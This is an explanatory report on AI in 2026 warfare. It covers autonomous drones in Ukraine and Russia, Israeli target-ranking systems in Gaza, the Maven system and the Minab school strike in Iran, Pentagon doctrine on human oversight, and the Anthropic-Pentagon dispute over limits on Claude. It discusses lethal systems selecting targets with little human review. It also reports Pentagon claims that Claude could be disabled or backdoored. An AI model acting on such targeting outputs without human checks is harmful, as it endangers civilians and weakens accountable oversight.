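The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* describes Zvook, a network of microphones that recognises drones by sound up to 4.8 kilometres away. It reports them to Delta within 12 seconds, during which a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 600 metres. Each station costs about $500.

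Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War told Euromaidan Press that Delta also gives Ukraine an advantage in developing AI, because it collects data that software can learn from. Russia was still trying to build an equivalent. But mistakes also spread through a shared map. If a crew marks a wrecked lorry as a rocket launcher, every unit that checks Delta may see a launcher.

### Ground robots and the "Army of Robots"

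FPV drones have made the roads near the front so dangerous that Ukraine increasingly sends ground robots to deliver supplies and collect the wounded. NDTV's *In 'Avengers* (2026) cites defence ministry figures of more than 25,000 such missions in August 2026 and about 112,000 between January and early September.

In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People steered the machines remotely, so the attack kept soldiers out of danger but did not show that robots could fight autonomously. In April 2026, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that Ukraine had captured a position using only robots and drones for the first time, and that the Russian defenders had surrendered.

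On 26 September 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, whom Zelensky had dismissed as defence minister in July, announced a private initiative called the Army of Robots. According to Tech.eu's *Make robots fight instead of people* (2026), Fedorov and his team plan to invest in companies, start their own projects and test the results with the military. Palantir's head, Alex Karp, is the first lead investor in Fedorov's separate defence-technology firm. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* that Fedorov wants tens of thousands of humanoid-like robots at $10,000 to $20,000 each. Twenty thousand would cost $200 million to $400 million, far less than the roughly €30 billion that Ukraine allocated for 9 million drones in 2026.

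The Indian Express' *Sacked Ukranian defence minister launches ‘Army of Robots’ initiative* lists two goals. A humanoid robot should kill an enemy soldier for the first time within six months, and robots should carry out the first successful assault without infantry within 12 months. The second goal closely resembles what Zelensky said had already happened in April. Soldiers would still have to occupy and hold the captured ground.

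Neither goal requires autonomy, since an operator could steer the robots throughout. The initiative's website calls for "full autonomy", but the narrator of its AI-generated launch video says that people control the systems from a safe distance. Steering 20,000 robots by hand would take thousands of operators and as many working radio links, while full autonomy would need recognition software far better than the drones had in 2026.

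### Russia's parallel effort

In spring 2026 Stepanenko described Russian drones that, much like Ukraine's, could pursue a target after an operator had chosen it. Russia's centralised industry can copy and mass-produce a successful design quickly. By late summer Ukrainian officials were describing Russian drones that also chose their own targets. Sergey Beskrestnov, Zelensky's adviser on defence technology, claimed in UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* that Ukrainian forces detected dozens a day near Zaporizhzhia. They were a version of the Molniya, a cheap winged drone.

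On 2 December 2026 Russia struck Kyiv with drones that had an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* of 5 December. She adds that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones over Kyiv may not have done so, because "autonomous guidance" can also mean navigation to a fixed address. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026), the American analyst Rob Lee says that Russia's automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, but he still expects Russia to put AI into more drones and cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

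### Who chose the target in Zaporizhzhia?

Bondar told Nover in March 2025 that neither side had yet deployed "killer robots" (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). Her view changed after a small Russian drone hit the wall of an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, killing three civilians. The New York Times investigated the strike with help from Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and forensic experts. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, in Rzeczpospolita, quotes Bondar's conclusion that, if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with an AI targeting system.

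| Evidence | What follows from it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas for reaching an operator | Nobody steered them during the attack | They could have followed a stored route |
| Specialists read the code in an unencrypted Nvidia computer | Developers had trained the software to attack certain objects, including propane tanks | Which object, if any, it recognised on 6 July |
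| Operators had sent the drone to a particular petrol station | People chose the place | Whether they also chose the target |

The accounts differ on where the computers came from. Hindustan Times reports that the evidence came from the drone's own module, while Rzeczpospolita reports that the journalists saw computers in two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. If the code came from those two, investigators had to infer that the third drone carried the same program.

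Whether the software selected the target also depends on how the target is defined. If the operators wanted to destroy the petrol station, the software only chose which part of it to hit, but if they sent the drone to look for any propane tank in the neighbourhood, the software selected the target itself. The drone apparently missed, as a piloted one might have done, and the three deaths did not result from the software mistaking people for something else.

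An earlier claim rests on weaker evidence. In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test near Chasiv Yar in mid-2024. According to dev.ua, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres and then switched to a "Terminator mode" in which they searched for targets on their own. Tom's Hardware reports that piloted drones later inspected the area and that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Pictures taken after the attack cannot show what the software recognised beforehand, and on a battlefield full of other weapons they may not show what killed the soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also works in an industry that benefits from such stories, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed his account.

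### Ukraine's policy and the problem of checking it

Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon in 2025, but its forces told CSIS that people made every decision to attack. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) reports Ukraine's official position that it does not field systems that select and attack targets without human involvement. It adds that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of interception, a ban that is hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's hands-off test.

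In September 2026 the ministry said that a human decides whether to use the technology. That wording would cover both a pilot who confirms a single lorry as the target and a commander who sends drones to search a district and never sees what they attack. Ukraine may already be using drones in the second way. Fedorov told The Times that Ukraine had spent recent months testing a fully autonomous system in occupied Crimea, according to Censor.NET's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*. He said the system had hit fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians.

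The Hornet, a Ukrainian drone for attacking supply routes, is another doubtful case. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), a weapons expert says Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a general area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs the drones onto military targets as they find them. He does not say whether a person approves each target. If nobody does, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

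As with South Korea's sentry gun, an outsider cannot tell by looking whether the drone or its pilot chose the target, and the explosion usually destroys the software that would show this. A drone without a radio link also leaves no video or record of an operator's commands. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to stop Russia from copying it, so an investigator who recovered a Hornet might not be able to tell what its makers had trained it to attack.

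## Machine-made target lists in Gaza and Iran

The software that armed forces used in Gaza and Iran helped produce lists of people and places to attack, and officers then approved the attacks. It worked at an earlier stage than the guidance modules on Ukrainian drones. Critics and defenders of the software disagree about how much the officers knew about a target when they approved an attack.

### Gospel and Lavender

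Israel's military reportedly used two such systems in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023. Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes structures as targets, such as buildings that militants may be using. The Conversation relays a report that it generates targets "almost automatically". According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many characteristics they matched, and people with high scores became potential targets. A third program, Where's Daddy?, alerted the military when someone on Lavender's list went home, often to their family.

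Lists of buildings and lists of people need different checks. An analyst can check a listed building against a recent photograph and find out who lives there. To check whether a listed man belongs to Hamas's military wing, the analyst has to go back to the intelligence behind his score, because a photograph cannot show membership.

The main account of Lavender is Abraham (2024), *‘Lavender’*, published in the Israeli magazine +972. It described a system with "little human oversight and a permissive policy for casualties". Abraham also identified the commander of the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 as the person who wrote *The Human-Machine Team*, a book published under a pen name in 2021 that promoted combining human and artificial intelligence.

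Lavender's list reportedly contained as many as 37,000 people at one point, and Israeli intelligence knew that the system identified militants correctly only about 90 per cent of the time. Longreads (2024) quotes an officer from the article who normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, only to make sure the target was male. Early in the war, officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence.

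All of this comes from six Israeli intelligence officers, whom +972 Magazine (2024) identifies only by initials. Fortune could not verify their claims. Many other outlets repeated the figures, but they relied on the same testimony and so add little evidence. The 20 seconds is one officer's description of their own practice, not an average for the army. Common Dreams quotes an officer called B., perhaps the same person, as saying that a human had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

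International Business Times UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* reports that the Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives and described its software as tools that help analysts gather and study intelligence. The military also said that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" of each target, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. In November 2023, however, it had acknowledged using automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender exists. The disagreement may partly be about wording, because a program can rank people for analysts to examine without making the final identification.

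The military's own records of how many names analysts rejected could largely settle how carefully they checked the list. If a tenth of the names were wrong, analysts who examined each one independently should have rejected a substantial number, so if they rejected almost none, they were approving the list without really checking it.

The 10 per cent error rate must refer to the people on the list, not the whole population. If Lavender had wrongly marked a tenth of Gaza's population of about 2.2 million, the errors alone would have exceeded 200,000, several times the length of the list. On a list of 37,000, a 10 per cent error rate means 3,700 people were not militants. The true number could be higher, because the data behind the system reportedly included some civil-defence workers. If the people who measured Lavender's accuracy used an equally loose definition of a militant, they would have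 counted a rescue worker on the list as a correct result.

Checking that a target was male would catch few of these mistakes, even if an officer spent ten minutes on it instead of 20 seconds, because the check doesn't show whether the target had links to Hamas.

### Hurried review or permissive rules

Kahn and colleagues write in a footnote to their study of West Point cadets that early reports that decisions were made in seconds were probably incorrect. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted under the rules of engagement. They cite a 2024 report by the journalist Elizabeth Dwoskin, but the footnote does not describe her evidence.

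According to Abraham's investigation, the rules were permissive, allowing up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking operative. The table uses a hypothetical army that attacks 100 people on a list, ten of whom are not militants. It compares a perfect review, which removes those ten people, with a stricter limit on bystander deaths, and assumes that every attack kills as many bystanders as the rule allows.

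| | Wrongly marked people killed | Bystanders killed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 bystanders allowed, no review | 10 | 1,500 |
| 15 bystanders allowed, perfect review | 0 | 1,350 |
| 1 bystander allowed, no review | 10 | 100 |

These figures support the view that permissive rules mattered more than hurried review. Under a limit of 15, even a perfect reviewer would prevent only about a tenth of the deaths. The figures are not estimates of deaths in Gaza, since many attacks would kill fewer people than the limit.

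Abraham told Democracy Now! that the targeting systems, combined with an "extremely permissive" bombing policy, led to the killing of entire families in their homes. The software also let officers apply that policy more often, since a staff that could identify only 50 militants by hand could not order 5,000 such attacks. Commanders could also set the score at which someone became a target. Lowering that score lengthens the list and usually increases the share of people on it who are not militants.

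### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. By 6 April the number of targets struck had passed 13,000, according to U.S. Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day over 38 days, roughly a third of the first day's pace.

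Many of these targets did not require a fast decision. LatestLY reports that General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said more than 4,000 of them emerged in real time. The other 9,000 or so were presumably sites that planners could examine beforehand, some of them years before the war.

Central Command used the Maven Smart System, which puts data from many sources on one map, to rank targets and match weapons to them. A Pentagon official said Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). In earlier wars, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes before the attack on Iran (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026).

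The contribution of language models is less clear. *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), published by The News International, relays a Washington Post report, based on three people familiar with Maven, that described Anthropic's Claude as part of the system. Reece (2026) quotes a passage in which two of the Post's sources said that "Maven, powered by Claude" suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder, citing the Guardian, adds that Palantir's system uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike.

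*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude: scanning and summarising documents. This may be compatible with the Post's account, because the Post's sources described Maven and Claude together, and other parts of Maven could have produced the coordinates and rankings. According to Amnesty International USA, Anthropic's chief executive said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

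Officials have insisted that people approved every attack. Cooper said in a video that AI could turn work that had taken hours or days "into seconds", but that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026). He did not name any system. In April he told reporters that humans were "always in the loop", according to The Morung Express' *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*. The Pentagon later said its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", NDTV reports.

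If accurate, these statements show that a person gave each order, but not how long the reviewers spent on a target, what information they had or how many recommendations they rejected. The West Point experiments cannot supply these details, because the cadets judged aircraft they could see, while an officer in Central Command had to judge whether years of intelligence about a building was still true.

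### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children died, and Iranian authorities reported at least 175 deaths in total.

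The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been part of it. Iran fenced off the site and converted it more than a decade ago, according to an Associated Press assessment in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Satellite images showed separate walls and entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch in 2018.

American intelligence still listed the school as a military site, according to a Washington Post finding cited in the Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a New York Times report that Central Command officers had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. One American analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

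President Trump initially suggested that Iran was responsible. Within days, investigators thought American forces had probably carried out the strike (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). On 13 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation by a general from outside Central Command (Fox News, *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*, 2026). In October officials said that the report had been almost complete for months, but that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The Pentagon had not released it by early December.

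The fullest account of the findings therefore comes from unnamed officials, who told Bloomberg that several failures together led to the strike. The intelligence was out of date, and the order for an overwhelming first attack shortened the time for checking targets. Hegseth had also cut many of the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the school. Such reviews were not mandatory but had become routine in recent years.

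The officials also said that some Central Command staff had relied too much on Maven. Staff entered the site into the system with its old classification, and it became a recommended target for the first day. Some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials did not know why they expected this. If that is right, these staff made an error of omission by taking the absence of a warning as a sign that the information was sound.

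Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. Albergotti's sources, who were former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, blamed the human analysts who missed the changes to the site. Officials also told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

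Most of these accounts agree that the mistake about the building existed before anyone entered it into Maven. They differ on whether trust in the software made people less likely to find the mistake. Bloomberg's sources are better placed to know, because they took part in the investigation and spoke after most of it was complete. But they described only parts of an unpublished report, so their claim of overreliance remains unconfirmed. There is no public evidence that a program mistook the school for a base. It is unknown whether Claude processed information about the site or influenced its place on the list.

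The case also differs from the responsibility gap that Matthias and Sparrow described, in which nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. Here, people had the information and authority to remove the school from the list, but the information did not reach those who approved the attack.

### The arithmetic of review

If each check takes *t* seconds, reviewing *n* targets takes *n* × *t* / 3,600 hours of work.

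| Number of targets | 20 seconds each | 10 minutes each | 1 hour each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (first day in Iran) | 5.6 hours | 167 hours | 1,000 hours |
| 13,000 (38 days in Iran) | 72 hours | 2,167 hours | 13,000 hours |
| 37,000 (Lavender's list at its reported peak) | 206 hours | 6,167 hours | 37,000 hours |

One person spending 20 seconds on each target could review the first day's targets in Iran in less than a working day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 21 people an eight-hour day, and spending an hour on each would take 125 people. About 50,000 American service members were in and around the Middle East at the time. A shortage of labour therefore does little to justify reviewing a target for only a few seconds, at least when targets are chosen in advance.

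One senior commander cannot do the same, because ten minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take a week without sleep. The commander has to depend on other people's checks. The remaining member of Central Command's civilian-harm team would have needed 21 working days to spend ten minutes on every target, while the original team of ten could have finished in just over two. According to Bloomberg, it is unclear whether their checks would have raised doubts about the school.

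Reviews of targets that emerge during the fighting are harder to schedule. The 4,000 in Iran averaged about 105 a day, which at ten minutes each would have taken a manageable total of less than 18 hours of review a day. But they would not have appeared evenly, and a mobile launcher may leave while an officer is still reviewing the previous target, so the reviewers would have needed spare capacity for the busiest hours.

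A RUSI commentary argues that where human judgment "sits in time" is becoming the central question of command. The Minab strike supports that argument, because analysts could have corrected the record years before the campaign began. Records of any fixed building can be corrected that early, so speeding up the last hours of planning need not make a target list worse if people have kept the records up to date.

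### What a legally adequate check requires

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified the protocol, but both accept a duty to take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, and the law of war sets no minimum time for the check. Twenty seconds might be enough to confirm that a launcher is firing at a town, but not to decide whether someone belongs to an armed group or whether a building is still part of a base.

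An adequate check of a building listed years earlier would compare old and recent images, search other intelligence databases and look at public information. The school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings, according to Reuters. The protocol also requires attackers to presume, when in doubt, that a school is not being used for military purposes. That presumption helps only if the file shows that the building is a school. A program that evaluates the legal grounds for a strike would have the same weakness, since it might correctly classify a naval base as a lawful target without detecting that the building is no longer part of one.

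Besides verifying the target, the attacker must estimate the harm to civilians, refrain from attacking if that harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and choose a weapon and a time that reduce that harm. A standard allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every low-ranking operative is difficult to reconcile with this duty, because the advantage of killing each one varies. In Minab, a strike at night would probably have killed far fewer children, even if the Americans had mistaken the school for a base.

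In September 2026 a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target in Minab, and that this "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was part of the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. The finding is not binding and is not a criminal conviction. To convict anyone, a court would have to establish what particular people knew and intended, and the unpublished Pentagon report may contain much of that evidence.

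### Software that looks for mistakes

Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the Minab strike by comparing satellite images or searching the internet. NDTV reported that targeting experts told Bloomberg an automated check of listed targets against public sites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to examine.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 targets are wrong. A program compares all 1,000 with recent images and public maps, and flags 16 of the wrong ones and 49 (5 per cent) of the 980 correct ones. People then spend an hour on each of the 65 flagged targets, which takes 65 hours. If they recognise all 16 mistakes, four remain. A ten-minute review of every target would take 167 hours, and might find none of the mistakes if the reviewers used only the outdated file.

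The 935 unflagged targets still included four mistakes. If reviewers took the absence of a flag as proof that a target was correct, they would repeat what some of Central Command's staff allegedly did with Maven. Checking a random sample of unflagged targets by hand would help an armed force estimate how many mistakes the program misses. Commanders could also cancel out the gain in accuracy by attacking five times as many targets. Albergotti partly acknowledges this danger when he warns of deadly errors at scale.

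Software can also estimate how many civilians an attack would endanger. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that the Israeli military apparently published by mistake, from systems that monitored evacuations and projected civilian harm in particular areas. An accurate projection could lead an officer to postpone a strike, but if the program predicts 14 civilian deaths and the rules allow 15, the attack could go ahead.

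After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. The Pentagon could test the new functions by mixing old records of converted buildings, including the original file on the school, with records of genuine military targets.

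## New doctrine, a new command and the Geneva talks, 2026

In April 2026, while a general was still investigating the Minab strike, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The document is unclassified, but the Pentagon did not announce or publish it, and the newest public edition dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text for a June report, which NDTV carried.

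### From approving to monitoring

A new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current systems, in which a person starts each action, with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The first of these changes corresponds to a step from level 5 to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and it matters most when a staff cannot keep up with the software. Suppose the software proposes 60 attacks an hour and an officer can properly examine 20. The other 40 wait if every attack needs approval, but go ahead unexamined if the officer only monitors. If one proposal in 20 is wrong, monitoring alone would allow an average of two wrongful attacks an hour.

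An "action" can be an attack, but software also starts an action when it sends a drone back for a second picture of a suspected launcher, and a mistake there wastes little more than fuel. It is unclear from the passages Bloomberg quoted which kind of action the chapter refers to.

The chapter is a forecast and does not authorize anyone to use such systems. Directive 3000.09 still requires a senior review for most autonomous weapons. But the directive governs weapons, so a headquarters would not need that review to let software start earlier steps of the targeting cycle, such as nominating targets or assigning drones to watch them.

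The rest of the document is more cautious. An appendix on automation says that "commanders are responsible for the priorities, effects, and timing" in their area and for obeying the law of war, whatever tools they use. The doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but does not supply them. It suggests AI could confirm a target by comparing data from several platforms, but this helps only if the platforms provide independent evidence.

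In response to Bloomberg, the Pentagon said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This statement about current practice is compatible with the new chapter, which describes a possible future. It also lets the Pentagon determine which decisions are critical. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said the revision drew on several years of exercises, wargames and other work, so the war against Iran may have had little influence on it.

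### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

In June President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Associated Press reports that he told the armed forces and intelligence agencies in a memorandum to adopt AI faster. He also called for systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". That phrase could apply equally to a machine that exceeds its orders and to a supplier that wants a say in how the military uses its product.

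The 90 days ran out in September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the defense secretary must notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and give the reasons, so Congress should hear of a new version even if the public does not. Until 2029 the Pentagon must also report every year on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

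Without a new text, nobody can compare the two versions clause by clause, but changes to some clauses would matter more than others. The Pentagon could keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and still change its policy substantially, because the phrase never required a human in the loop. Exempting more weapons from the senior review would be a larger change, especially if the exemptions grew to cover attacks on people. So would returning a system to service without new tests after its software has learned something new. The Pentagon could also tighten the directive by extending it to software that recommends targets.

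Congress could remove some of the uncertainty by writing the directive's requirements into law, an option the Congressional Research Service lists alongside limits on funding. So far Congress has passed no law on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be.

Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Florida that he could imagine AI determining which targets to hit, but that people must be confident "it's going to deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". This standard concerns results more than the role people play in the loop. To apply it, commanders would need error rates from realistic trials, and the Pentagon has seldom published such rates.

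The Financial Times reported in June that Britain was considering a similar change, which would let AI choose targets. That could mean software that ranks targets for an officer to approve, as Maven does, or a weapon that attacks without approval. Britain's old promise to keep its weapons under human control might not rule out even the second, since a minister could argue that whoever activates a weapon controls it.

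### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

While the Pentagon was revising its own rules, it was also in dispute with Anthropic, a supplier that wanted to keep limits on how its Claude models were used. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and support offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

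In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded a contract for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but said that current models were not reliable enough to power them. The company also argued that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, a promise to obey the law would give Americans little protection from such surveillance.

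The Pentagon argued that the president and his commanders decide how to fight, and that no company should have "veto power" over them. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. A commander under attack could not wait for that call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any other part in military decisions. Amodei had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

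On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply it without the limits. If Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because one implied that Claude was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The next day the United States attacked Iran, using a targeting system that included Claude.

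Michael explained the risk in a memorandum three days after the announcements, writing that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during an operation, and that the model was a black box that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. Anthropic replied with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that a deployed Claude model does not change, that the company cannot access it or shut it down, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, and argued instead that it could not trust the company.

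The models are still unpredictable despite the concession. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their concern applies to every supplier's language models. It is also close to Anthropic's own reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons, though the two sides drew opposite conclusions from it.

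### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws with different wording, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | California district court, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on defence purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
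| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Must the motive be hostile? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No, it acted over a contract dispute |
| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |

The appeals court's reasoning depended on the meaning of "manipulate". According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority considered it manipulation for Anthropic to limit what Claude will do through training, whatever the motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously", it must also refer to hostile or deceptive conduct. Otherwise, she argued, the government could blacklist any contractor that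 enforced terms the government disliked. The article adds that the majority's reading might also cover a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay.

The majority could cite the broader wording Congress chose in the later law. It also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of every system that used Claude. The same court had refused in April to suspend the ban after weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supplies during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

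The California judge gave more weight to what officials did after the announcements. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. In April the government discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. The judge concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic and did not really fear sabotage.

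Because the courts ruled on different laws, the Pentagon lost one designation but kept the other, and it can still forbid contractors to use Claude in Pentagon work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Its main complaint was that the panel had stretched a law about hostile foreign suppliers to cover every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request in November because it saw no question of broad importance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

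Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to select targets. By April, no public evidence had emerged that the Pentagon used Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. But American law does not prohibit such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive that governs them. A company that accepts "all lawful uses" therefore accepts any use that a later version of the directive allows.

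### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would combine the services' scattered drone programmes under a four-star officer. He named the project after the 1415 Battle of Agincourt, where English archers with longbows beat a larger army of armoured French troops. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) points out that France eventually won the war. The archers had also practised for years, so buying longbows would not have been enough.

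The project's leaders set these dates in a memorandum of 30 November:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2026 | Send guidance to the forces and tell the services to create careers in robotics |
| 31 December 2026 | Confer with Congress on the powers the command would need |
| 7 January 2027 | Nominate a commander |
| 1 October 2027 | Begin initial operations |

The command is meant to work with industry to build large numbers of cheap uncrewed systems quickly, and to win "the cost exchange". A $50,000 drone that makes an enemy fire a $1 million missile wins that exchange even if its software cannot tell a launcher from a lorry. The mission statement Vincent quotes contains no measure of how well the machines identify targets or troops can supervise them. This is a serious omission, because the Pentagon had already judged Replicator largely by the number of machines delivered.

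Accounts differ on whether Congress must approve the command. Vincent writes that Congress must pass a law to create a command of this type. According to the National Law Review, the president can create one himself and notify Congress, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Under the memorandum, Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act, which is consistent with the second account.

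The Senate Armed Services Committee has its own version in Section 917 of its annual defence bill, which would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with a separate budget, separate career fields and the authority to run operational tests. The command's purchasing powers would be narrower than those Hegseth described. Only the Senate's bill contained the provision, so it might not survive negotiations with the House.

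Until the command exists, the unmanned-systems office that has been sending drones to the Middle East has most of the practical influence. Williams (2026) reported in July, in *Under new management*, that Hegseth created the office by memorandum. The office recommends how to divide money among the services, which keep most of the funds, and is designing a faster way to buy equipment. Each service will set up its own branch of the new command, according to Myers and Tucker (2026) in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

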